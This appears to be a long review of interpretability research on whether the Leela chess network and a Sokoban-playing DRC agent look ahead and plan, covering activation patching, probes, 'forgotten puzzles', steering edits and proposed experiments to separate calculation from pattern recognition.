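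Jenner and p.b. are closer on how much look-ahead contributes overall. Jenner disputes that p.b. has ruled out a substantial contribution, but finds it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead. He told Filan that the network probably always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics often settle the move anyway. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), which reports the effects of several kinds of further training on BT4, gives some indirect support for this. The version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains in tactics but became much worse at chess overall, losing about 260 rating points. A player rated 260 points below an opponent can expect to score about 18%. This result doesn't measure look-ahead directly, since the extra training may have taught more patterns and damaged other abilities.

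The remaining dispute is partly about how to describe the possibilities. p.b. thinks that a network moving from patterns towards an algorithm should reach a turning point, after which it needs less stored knowledge and begins to discard it. Researchers have seen this happen in networks trained on toy tasks, but p.b. doubts that it happened in Leela. Jenner agrees that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but sees no such turning point. He thinks Leela is far from both extremes, a table that lists a move for every position and a tree search without heuristics. By the end of the discussion, he could not name an experiment for which the two would clearly predict different results.

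### Longer lines

Cruz extended the original experiments to later moves and to second lines of play. He sorts the puzzles by where the pieces land, giving each move a digit for its target square and repeating the digit when a later move lands on the same square. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares. In a 11223, the opponent twice captures the piece that has just moved, and the player's last move goes to a new square.

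In most kinds of five-move puzzle, patching the target square of the 5th move lowers the log-odds of the correct 1st move. The effect is strong in 11223 puzzles and very weak in 11233 puzzles, where the player's last move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. Patching the target square of the 7th move has small effects. A probe can predict that square only slightly better from Leela than from a network with random parameters, so seven moves is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

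The puzzle types differ in a regular way. In any three consecutive moves that begin and end with the player's own, the third matters most if the opponent has just captured on the square where the player's previous move landed, less if all three moves land on different squares, and least if the player recaptures on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found this order for moves 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, but it held only partly for moves 5 to 7.

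The attention head L12H12 behaves in much the same way. In 11223 puzzles it carries information back from the 5th-move square to both the 3rd and the 1st, just as it does from the 3rd to the 1st in 112 puzzles. It therefore responds more to the arrangement of squares than to how far ahead the moves are. There are exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where the head draws on the 3rd-move square although Cruz's rule predicts the 5th.

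This counts against the simplest version of the pattern account, in which the network stores each combination separately. Such a network would not need one head that does the same job at different depths. But p.b. never denied that stored patterns could use general components, and Cruz himself describes what the head does as general pattern matching.

Cruz also found that the mechanism depends on how the line ends. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in five-move lines that don't. A textbook tree search would go through the moves the same way in both cases and differ only in how it scored the final position. Leela seems to have developed partly separate machinery for finding checkmates, which puts it somewhere between a list of memorised combinations and a general procedure.

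### Two lines at once

To look for signs of search, and not only of look-ahead along one line, Cruz selected positions in which Leela gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. He also required a clear continuation after both moves, no checkmate, and different target squares for the 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines. Of roughly four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. He shows patching results for four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

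When Cruz patched the target square of the 3rd move in one of the two lines, the probability of the *first* move in the other line often rose. A player who compares the lines would behave this way, because if the follow-up in one line stops working, the other becomes more attractive.

The experiment shows that Leela holds information about both follow-ups at the same time, and that each supports its own first move. The earlier experiments had shown this only for a single line. The new result doesn't show that Leela compares the two moves, because its move probabilities have to add up to one and in these positions most of the probability is on two moves. Anything that makes B's first move less likely will therefore tend to make A's more likely, with or without a comparison.

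Further evidence suggests that Leela scores candidate moves largely in parallel. Lin and colleagues decomposed BT4's activations into features, components that each respond to something fairly specific, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they identified the 100 most influential features. The two sets overlapped by only about 7% on average, and by less than 2% when BT4 strongly preferred one of the moves. Switching off features in one set affected the rest of that set much more than it affected the other set. Either separate branches of a search or separate stored patterns, each recommending its own move, could produce these results.

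An informal experiment by Jenner's team comes closer to showing evaluation. Jenner told Filan that the team set up positions in which two different first moves lead to mate. When they disrupted one of the mates inside the network, the value head still gave a high chance of winning, and the estimate fell only when they disrupted both. A search program behaves this way because it takes the value of the best available line. But the team tried this on only a few puzzles and never turned it into a proper experiment.

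Cruz wanted to study similar positions, with two ways to force mate in two after a sacrifice, but found none among the Lichess puzzles. He constructed some by hand, and even in fairly simple ones Leela sometimes chose neither mate. He suggests that such positions may never have come up in its training. That should matter little if Leela calculates, since a mate in two is easy to calculate even in an unfamiliar position. But Leela was trained to win, not to win quickly, so choosing another strong move over a mate isn't necessarily a mistake.

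Cruz concludes that he cannot tell whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. p.b.'s argument applies to Cruz's longer lines too, because a stored five-move combination would include the condition that the 5th-move square is available. But p.b. also argues that pattern recognition can never find very deep combinations, because there are so many that almost every one is new. Strong effects from the 11th or 13th move would therefore be hard to explain without calculation, but in Leela the effects have almost disappeared by the 7th. A network might look that far ahead by linking short patterns, and if it also judged where they led, it would be doing something close to calculation.

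### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The most direct approach is to control a network's training data. p.b. proposes training one network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. For one chosen tactic, the trainers would remove all the examples from the mate-prediction data but keep them in the move-prediction data. The network would then learn which moves to play without any label showing that they lead to mate. If it calculates, it can follow its own moves to the final position and recognise the mate there. If it relies on stored patterns, p.b. expects it to fail to predict the mate. Jenner thinks the outcome would depend on how broad the tactic is and how much of the network the two outputs share, and he expects the network to succeed on a narrow tactic in any case.

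Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, came closest to this, though with a different network. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's moves, after removing every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. On puzzles of kinds it had never seen, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on familiar kinds. It found the complete solution to 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the familiar ones.

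The network clearly learned more than a list of positions. But a tactic usually works the same way with or without a third queen on the board, so patterns learned from ordinary positions would often carry over. To distinguish calculation from recognising long patterns, the researchers would have had to withhold a tactic from training rather than a set of pieces. The network did much worse on withheld positions that were not puzzles, agreeing with Stockfish in about 30% of them, compared with 56% of ordinary test positions.

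Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play two variants of chess. One of them, Chess960, keeps the rules and the goal but shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, its ratings in the two games were nearly equal, perhaps because human players also rely on memorised openings. Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, so the network's drop from third to fifth suggests that its strength depends partly on familiarity with the positions.

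The other variant, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last, winning 107 of its 500 games. This result is weaker evidence about calculation, since a network could calculate well and still lose because it evaluates the resulting positions by the wrong goal.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used Chess960 to examine the internals of another transformer of the same size. They trained probes to detect concepts such as control of the centre in standard positions, then applied them to 240 Chess960 positions. The accuracy of their best probes fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were trained only on standard positions, which may explain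 part of the fall. Recognising a well-placed knight also doesn't require calculation.

Random positions would be a cleaner test of tactics. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes how to make them for testing language models. A program places the pieces at random and uses fewer pawns than usual, because most of the familiar patterns are in the pawn structure. The resulting positions are mostly tactical, and similar ones could be given to Leela. Short tactics such as forks would still look familiar, so the best problems would be long ones that combine several tactics in unusual ways.

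p.b. also suggests retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. If Leela has a general procedure for following moves, it should be able to reuse most of it, whereas many patterns for attacking a resisting opponent would be useless. Jenner expects Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly because of knowledge that is closer to pattern recognition, so faster learning alone would not settle the matter.

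Cruz proposes testing the network with slightly changed rules. This has a similar drawback, because Leela learned during training how the pieces move and may have no way to apply a new rule without retraining. A network that looks ahead using only the old moves would still fail such a test.

No one appears to have combined a test of this kind with the experiments on Leela's internals. Researchers could train a similar network on data with every case of a bishop blocking a rook's mate removed, then give it the knight puzzle with a black bishop added on d2. Moving the knight from f4 opens the bishop's path to h6. If the network did not play the sacrifice, but patching h6 made it do so, it would have calculated a consequence that no stored pattern of this combination could have supplied.

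## Why does the chess network sometimes find the winning move and play another?

Leela's last few layers tend to move probability from sharp moves to cautious ones. This makes the network play better in most positions, but in some puzzles the earlier layers rank the winning move first and the last few then rank another move above it. Sandmann and colleagues first reported such puzzles in August 2025, in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, their late 2026 revision of that paper, tests whether look-ahead still operates in these puzzles and what displaces the winning move.

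### Reading a move from every layer

Leela produces move probabilities only after its last layer. To see which move scores highest at an earlier layer, researchers can use the *logit lens*, which skips the remaining layers and feeds the earlier layer's activations straight into the part of the network that scores moves.

In Leela this takes some care. Each layer has two sublayers, one for attention and one that processes every square separately. If *h* is the list of activations at a square, each sublayer computes

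*h*′ = LayerNorm(α*h* + *f*(*h*))

Here *f*(*h*) is what the sublayer contributes, α is a constant of about 2.34, and LayerNorm rescales the result. In most current language models, later layers only add to a running total, so one can read an earlier layer by skipping the later ones and rescaling once at the end. In Leela, each later layer also rescales the total, and the move-scoring part was trained on activations that had gone through all of that rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set *f*(*h*) to zero in every layer after the one they want to read, but keep the rescaling.

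Some versions of the logit lens train a small decoder for each layer to predict the final output. Sandmann and colleagues don't train decoders, because these would learn to hide the differences between layers that matter here.

A readout of this kind gives the move that the network would play if its later layers contributed nothing. The network never has to play that way, so the readouts might have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the readouts play a tournament against one another. The ratings rise from 609 after the first layer to 1,117 after layer 11, 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.) The readouts clearly contain chess knowledge, but until the last three layers they play like weak amateurs. Their rankings of the possible moves also bear little relation to the final ranking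 until about layer 12. In GPT-2, by contrast, agreement with the final output grows almost steadily from layer to layer.

### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the correct first move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, which gives check and forces mate. The readouts give these probabilities to the winning capture, to another queen capture with check, and to the queen retreat that the network finally prefers:

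| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The retreat to c8 loses, and so do the network's next two choices.

An early lead doesn't mean much by itself. The winning capture already has 46% after the first layer, when the network can hardly have computed anything. Early readouts seem to be high for captures in general, and here one of the captures happens to win. The change at layer 12 is more interesting, because there the network separates the winning capture from the losing one. That layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information back from the squares of future moves.

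To collect more cases, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but kept those in which the correct move is the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They also required that, once the first move has been played, the network gives more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution. This removes puzzles whose continuation the network can't find, and left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In 98.3% of these, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

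Most cases are less extreme than the queen example. The correct move's median probability is 26% after layer 13 and 16% in the output, and in more than half of the puzzles another move has already overtaken it by layer 13. In one puzzle, the correct queen sacrifice gets 36.0% and a pawn move gets 36.1%. In another, a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% after layer 10 to 12%, but the rook check that the network plays instead keeps the game about level.

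Four other Leela networks of various sizes and generations also forget puzzles. The main network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the paper's figures imply that roughly two fifths of its failures are forgotten puzzles. In the other failures, no layer has the solution.

### Look-ahead still operates

Perhaps look-ahead simply breaks down in these puzzles. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main tests from the original study.

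Activation patching gives the same pattern as before. Across 5,597 forgotten puzzles, the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves matter far more than other squares. An individual puzzle counted as showing look-ahead if patching the 3rd-move square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares, and 85.9% of the puzzles met this criterion.

Cutting the one connection in head L12H12 from the 3rd-move square to the 1st-move square lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it has a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In the queen example, it lowers the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the head was still raising the probability of that move even though the network played another.

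On "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the winning move but plays another, a probe identifies the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of puzzles, since probes trained on a random network also do worse on the forgotten ones.

The evidence so far doesn't show that look-ahead put the correct move in first place. The middle layers might have favored it for a crude reason, such as a general bias toward captures, which the later layers then corrected. A further experiment tests this on 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead is present and the correct move still leads after layer 13. Cutting the connection in L12H12 removes the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections does so in 9.8%. Another head, L13H3, partly duplicates L12H12. Cutting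 the corresponding connection in both heads removes the move from first place in 44.4% of the puzzles, compared with 7.5% for cutting the strongest other connection in each.

In a large share of these puzzles, the correct move ranked first because of information about the player's next move. Sandmann and colleagues reasonably treat the percentages as lower bounds, since the information can also travel by other routes. In some of the remaining puzzles, though, the correct move may have ranked first for simpler reasons. The experiment also doesn't settle whether Leela calculates or recognises long patterns.

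### What the value head recognises

Sandmann and colleagues also gave the value head two positions for each forgotten puzzle, one after the correct move and one after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher.

Each rating comes from a separate run on a new board, where the winning line is one move closer, so a high rating after the correct move does not show that the network evaluated the original position as won. In the original position, the value head gives an average winning chance of 21.6% for forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% for solved ones. After the correct move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the queen example, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. The value head and the policy therefore agree in the run that chooses the move, and neither output indicates a won position.

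The researchers explain the low estimates by how the value head learned. It predicts the results of games that Leela plays against itself, so its estimate should reflect the moves that the network tends to choose. If π(*m* | *s*) is the probability of move *m* in position *s*, and *V*(*s*, *m*) is the value after that move, then one expects

*V*(*s*) = Σ<sub>m</sub> π(*m* | *s*) · *V*(*s*, *m*)

For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move. The estimate includes the win but weights it by the small probability that the network gives the move.

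In the test on composed problems, p.b. took a moderate estimate as a sign that Leela had not found the mate, but part of the shortfall could come from the probability that Leela still gave to losing moves. This explanation works less well for problems where the estimate fell to zero even though Leela ranked the winning move first.

### A late preference for cautious play

Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers favour cautious play, such as protecting one's own king and avoiding sacrifices, and therefore displace the correct move. The paper calls this "safety", which here means only safe chess.

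To measure this preference, they used the 2016 version of Stockfish, whose handwritten formulas score features of a position such as king safety and threats. For each legal move *m*, they calculated the change Δ*c*<sub>m</sub> that it makes to a feature *c*. They then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability that layer ℓ gives the move:

Δ*c*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>m</sub> π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) · Δ*c*<sub>m</sub>

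The analysis covered 10,000 positions from games between computers. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This shows that the network grows more cautious in the same layers where it comes to favor the correct moves less. To test whether the caution causes the drop, the researchers used steering. For each feature, they calculated the small change to the activations that would most increase the full network's preference for it. They averaged these changes over ordinary game positions and all 64 squares to get a single direction of 768 numbers. They then added or subtracted this direction at every square.

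The best result came from a change at layer 13 that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate on the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose its strength. Changes in random directions helped much less. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

On the general set, steering let the network solve 519 puzzles it had missed, but also made it fail 129 it had solved. The gains included 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering. Steering can't have solved these by restoring a move that an earlier layer had put first, so it must partly work by making bold moves more likely in general. Bold moves are right much more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so a higher solve rate need not mean better play, as with the version of BT4 that Miłosz and colleagues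 trained only on puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues checked a related objection, that their features might simply pick out captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that track these moves more closely recover somewhat more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four features that measure caution or aggression recover clearly more than this correlation predicts, especially the one for the opponent's threats. The fourth, which measures the safety of the player's own king, recovers only slightly more.

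Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence about the final layer. Steering the network there toward exposing the opponent's king raises the solve rate to 92.1% and recovers 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the readouts stay close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the correct move's gain appears in the final layer. The early change therefore seems mainly to reduce how much the final layer suppresses the correct move, rather than to help the network find it sooner.

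The account is incomplete. Stockfish's formulas stand in for whatever the network represents, and they score only the position after a single move. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the components that produce the preference for caution, whereas Jenner and colleagues identified L12H12 for look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues also ran their causal tests on only one network. Miłosz and colleagues, who build on the finding, note that it comes from a smaller network than BT4, the one they study.

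### Would training have asked for the cautious move?

Leela's policy network learned to imitate a search. If that search also preferred cautious moves in these positions, the last layers would be doing what they were trained to do, and the failure would come from the training objective.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from Leela's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. The policy is trained to match the share of visits that the search gives to each move. On average, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits, and in 99.4% of the puzzles it visited that move most often. Training on these positions would have pushed the policy toward the winning move, but they most likely never came up.

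The final layer usually brings the network's output closer to the search result. On solved puzzles, it raises the correct move's median probability from 47% to 80%, and in about 93% of cases its output is closer to the search result than the layer 13 readout is. On forgotten puzzles, the layer 13 readout is closer in 77.5% of cases. The final layer has apparently learned an adjustment that works for the positions in its training data and also applies it to positions where it does harm. Removing the layer would weaken the network's play overall, since the layer adds about 600 rating points.

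Leela's search corrects most of these mistakes, which stand when the network plays without it. The search finds the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles after examining eight positions and in 99.1% with a limit of 2,048. This works because the value head usually rates the position as winning once the search has tried the move. If the layer 13 readout guides the search instead of the final output, the success rate after eight positions rises to 75.3%.

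### Predicting behaviour from a mechanism

In forgotten puzzles, the head L12H12 is active and raises the correct move's probability, but other parts of the network lower it by more. A researcher who knew only that L12H12 carries information about a coming checkmate might therefore wrongly predict that Leela will play the combination. To predict the move, the researcher would also have to know what else affects the choice and how strongly it does so in that kind of position.

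A wrong move does not show that the network lacked the information to find the right one. One fixed change to the activations at layer 13 makes Leela solve most of the forgotten puzzles, which a test of its moves alone would count as beyond its ability. When a system might have dangerous abilities, failing a test is therefore weak evidence that it lacks them.

Late layers play different roles in different networks. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies language models that answer a factual question wrongly even though the right answer can be decoded from their activations. The models' bias towards the wrong answer correlates with word frequency, but removing the bias rarely restores the right answer, so the remedy that worked in chess mostly fails in these models. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes the reverse of a forgotten puzzle, in which the middle layers of a language model favour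 a wrong answer and the late layers correct it. Weakening the late layers caused errors mainly on the questions that had needed this correction, though the result held only partly in a second model.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) shows that findings can depend heavily on which layer researchers examine. It studies a language model that plays a board game, using 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves. When the researchers replaced the model's activations on one board with those from the other at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 didn't change its choices. In Leela, the middle layers do influence the move, but in the queen example, someone who read the network only up to layer 12 would predict the wrong move with 88% confidence.

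## Does the Sokoban network hold a plan that drives its actions?

The Sokoban network holds a plan that drives its actions, and the evidence is strongest for the routes along which it pushes boxes. Two groups read the upcoming routes from the DRC's activations, edited the activations to represent a different direction, and saw the agent take it. Nobody has yet done the equivalent in Leela by editing its activations to make it prepare a different future move.

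### Good play without a built-in planner

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on 900,000 computer-generated levels, with no guidance except the reward. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of the standard test levels. A large ResNet, which has many layers but carries nothing over from one step to the next, solved 96%. I2A, an agent designed to simulate the results of its own actions, solved 84%. The DRC also learned much faster. After 20 million steps, it solved 80% of the levels, while the ResNet solved 14%.

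Memorised solutions can't explain how well DRC(3,3) plays. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per step.

High scores on standard levels are weak evidence of planning, because many of these levels are easy. To get harder ones, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they wiped at every step, and built a "medium" set from levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the "hard" set, they kept levels that met the same criterion and that a trained DRC(3,3) also failed to solve in ten attempts.

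The 5% gain from thinking steps comes from the medium set. As with the filtered chess puzzles, the selection probably favours the mechanism researchers were looking for, since a network without memory can't build on its earlier computation. The gain could also come from the hidden state, which is blank at the start of a level and may need a few steps to settle. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out what it does with the extra time.

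### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues looked for information that a planning agent would need, watched how it developed as the network computed, and altered it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. They guessed that the network would store its plans square by square, because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends only on its neighbours. Besides the probes for the direction of the next box push, they trained probes to predict whether the agent will step onto a square again, and if so from which direction.

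The correct answers come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so a probe scores well by predicting the agent's actual behavior, including its mistakes.

For most squares the correct answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used macro F1, which scores each of the five possible answers separately, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the five scores. In the network's middle layer, the box probe scores about 93 out of 100 and the agent probe about 86. Probes of the same size trained on the raw board score about 25 and 23.

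The network also stores this information about each square at that square's position in its activations. When Bush and colleagues let the probes see the eight surrounding squares as well, the score for boxes doubled to about 52 for probes reading the raw board, since where a box can go depends partly on the squares around it. The score for probes reading the network's activations hardly rose, because the activations at the square itself already contained the information.

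The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows, but the arrows don't show when the agent will make each move. Bush and colleagues trained other probes to predict the agent's action one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on up to ten. These probes could read a whole layer at once, but they did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The network seems to store where each box will go without an explicit list of actions for each moment, so the arrows alone often don't show which route the agent will follow first.

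The map becomes more accurate when the network has time to compute. Each run through the three layers is called a *tick*, and each step has three ticks, so five thinking steps provide 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 episodes, the probes' scores in all three layers rose with the number of ticks. The agent stood still during these steps, so it could not have learned anything new about the level. If the network's blank initial state just needed time to settle, that would not obviously explain why the probes got better at predicting moves the agent had yet to make.

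Thinking steps help the agent on the corridor levels, where an obvious first push seals off a second box. Bush and colleagues built versions with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. The agent solved at least half of the 2-square levels without any thinking steps, but needed three steps to solve half of the 14-square levels. This fits a plan that spreads across the board a few squares at a time and must reach the corridor's entrance before the agent acts.

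Bush and colleagues argue that the agent evaluates its plans, and as evidence they show cases where the map changes after they alter the board. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted to a way around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three of the five examples shown and did not change in the other two. These are selected examples from handmade levels, and they are only weak evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, since a new wall might directly suppress the arrows next to it.

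### Writing in a different route

To test whether the map guides the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In others, three boxes are next to their targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. They made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

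The researchers then used the probes' vectors to steer the agent towards the long route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
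|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The highest figure is 98.8%, for the agent's route, but random vectors also sent the agent the long way in more than a quarter of cases, though this varied widely between vectors. Almost any disturbance along the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid it. For boxes in the third layer, random vectors almost never worked, so the 80.6% there is harder to explain by disruption alone.

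The researchers marked only the start of the long route, or the first push of a single box. In the examples they show, they could use the probes to read the rest of the long route from the network four steps later. The network had extended the altered plan by itself, which is stronger evidence than a single changed action would be.

Another experiment used the edits to improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues collected 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. They then added an arrow leading into the corridor, or an arrow pushing the nearest box out of the way, and gave the agent no extra time. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Damage to a network seldom makes it play better, so this result is hard to attribute to disruption. The edit seems to have supplied part of the plan that the network would have needed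 more time to work out.

The map and the benefit from thinking time also appear together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The copies with more readable maps gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels. One would expect this if the network uses the time to improve the map. But many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the steering experiments.

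### Hard levels and smaller edits

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues' network. They object that most of Bush and colleagues' handmade levels don't require long-term planning. (The corridor levels do, but the main steering results come from the levels with two routes.) They therefore trained and tested their probes on the hard set, whose levels an agent can't solve by always taking the nearest reward.

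The best probe predicts the direction in which a box will leave each square. In a game limited to 120 steps, it gives the right direction for at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happen. The 90% covers only pushes that took place. The F1 score, which also penalises predictions of pushes that never happened, is 86.

The researchers also changed the method of intervention. A fixed vector can be too large at one square and too small at another. If *h* is the activations, *p* the probe's vector for the desired direction and α a chosen strength, they replaced *h* with

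*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *p* · *h*)

If the desired direction already scores at least α, the formula changes nothing. Otherwise, it raises the score to exactly α with the smallest change to the activations. The researchers also set the scores of the other four answers to zero. They edited only the current square of the relevant box, target or agent, and checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly.

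| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect covers 24,000 attempts. Box edits tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box, for example against a wall with no target along it, and this accounted for many of the failures. The researchers therefore calculated a best-case effect. They tried all three alternative directions in each situation and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box. This measure is generous because it allows three attempts per situation.

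The average of 49.3% is lower than the results from the handmade levels, but each edit changed the plan at only one square in the middle of a difficult level and left the old route on the rest of the map. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the resulting contradictions caused some of the failures. Disruption alone probably doesn't explain the successes, since edits with two of the other probes worked only about 5% of the time.

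When the researchers stopped editing the map, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead. It therefore keeps revising the map as the game goes on, rather than just carrying out whatever someone writes into it.

The DRC has a causally represented plan as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, since a simple probe can read the coming pushes from the network's activations, and altering those activations changes the pushes. In one level, the probe's map changed from one route for a box to another, but they found no evidence of search, in which the network would hold several complete plans at once and compare their values. They report this with low confidence, because the network might score plans in a form that their probes could not detect.

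### Boxes first, then the agent

The two groups seem to disagree about which part of the plan matters more. Bush and colleagues steered the agent's route in up to 98.8% of cases and a box's route in up to 80.6%. Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits to the box plan worked about seven times as often as edits to the agent's route. Most of the difference probably comes from the groups' different tests.

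One cause is whether the agent is pushing a box. In the levels Bush and colleagues used for steering the agent, it is walking towards the boxes and has none to push, so no box route competes with its walking route. In the hard levels, it is often pushing a box, and the box's route already determines where it must go. Taufeeque and colleagues later studied the same network and found that the channels storing the walking route affect the agent only when it isn't pushing anything. Bush and colleagues' experiments had not separated the steps where the agent pushes a box from those where it doesn't.

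A small experiment in the 2024 study supports this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues built the kind of level that Bush and colleagues used, with one box next to its target and two equally good paths for the agent to reach the box. Using their agent probe, they could consistently steer the agent down whichever path they chose.

The edits also differed in size. Bush and colleagues marked the entire short route as "never" at every step. When they skipped this and only pointed the agent towards the long route, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's route than for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues did not mark off a route in this way.

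Some of the weakness comes from the agent probe. In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues identified individual "path channels" that hold the routes. Editing these channels without probes raised the success rate from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's route, but only from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. They conclude that the probes had also used channels that only correlate with the agent's moves. The two groups' agent probes also differ in that Bush and colleagues' predicts the direction from which the agent will enter a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues' predicts the direction in which it will leave. Bush and colleagues tested both versions on their own network and found the leaving direction somewhat harder to read.

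Even allowing for all this, the network appears to plan box routes before the agent's route. Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plans contain fewer mistakes about boxes than about the agent, and that most of the mistakes about the agent occur in stretches where it isn't pushing anything. They also trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers on Sokoban. Its box routes were easiest to decode at around the tenth block and its walking routes at around the sixteenth, as one would expect if the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how to walk there.

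Both groups think the DRC mainly plans for boxes and fills in the agent's movements where needed. This order matters to the question of whether the network plans over outcomes, because the box plan describes changes to the board, while the walking route is closer to a list of the network's outputs.

### Walking in circles

Researchers impose thinking steps on the agent. In normal play, it has to choose a direction at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often gains time anyway by *pacing*, their term for walking in a small loop back to where it began without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in their version of the game, so one might expect training to have eliminated these loops.

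Their experiments with forced thinking steps suggest why it didn't. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. During those steps, the routes that the probe could read became longer and more accurate. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. Extra time seems to help largely by preventing an early push that makes the level unsolvable.

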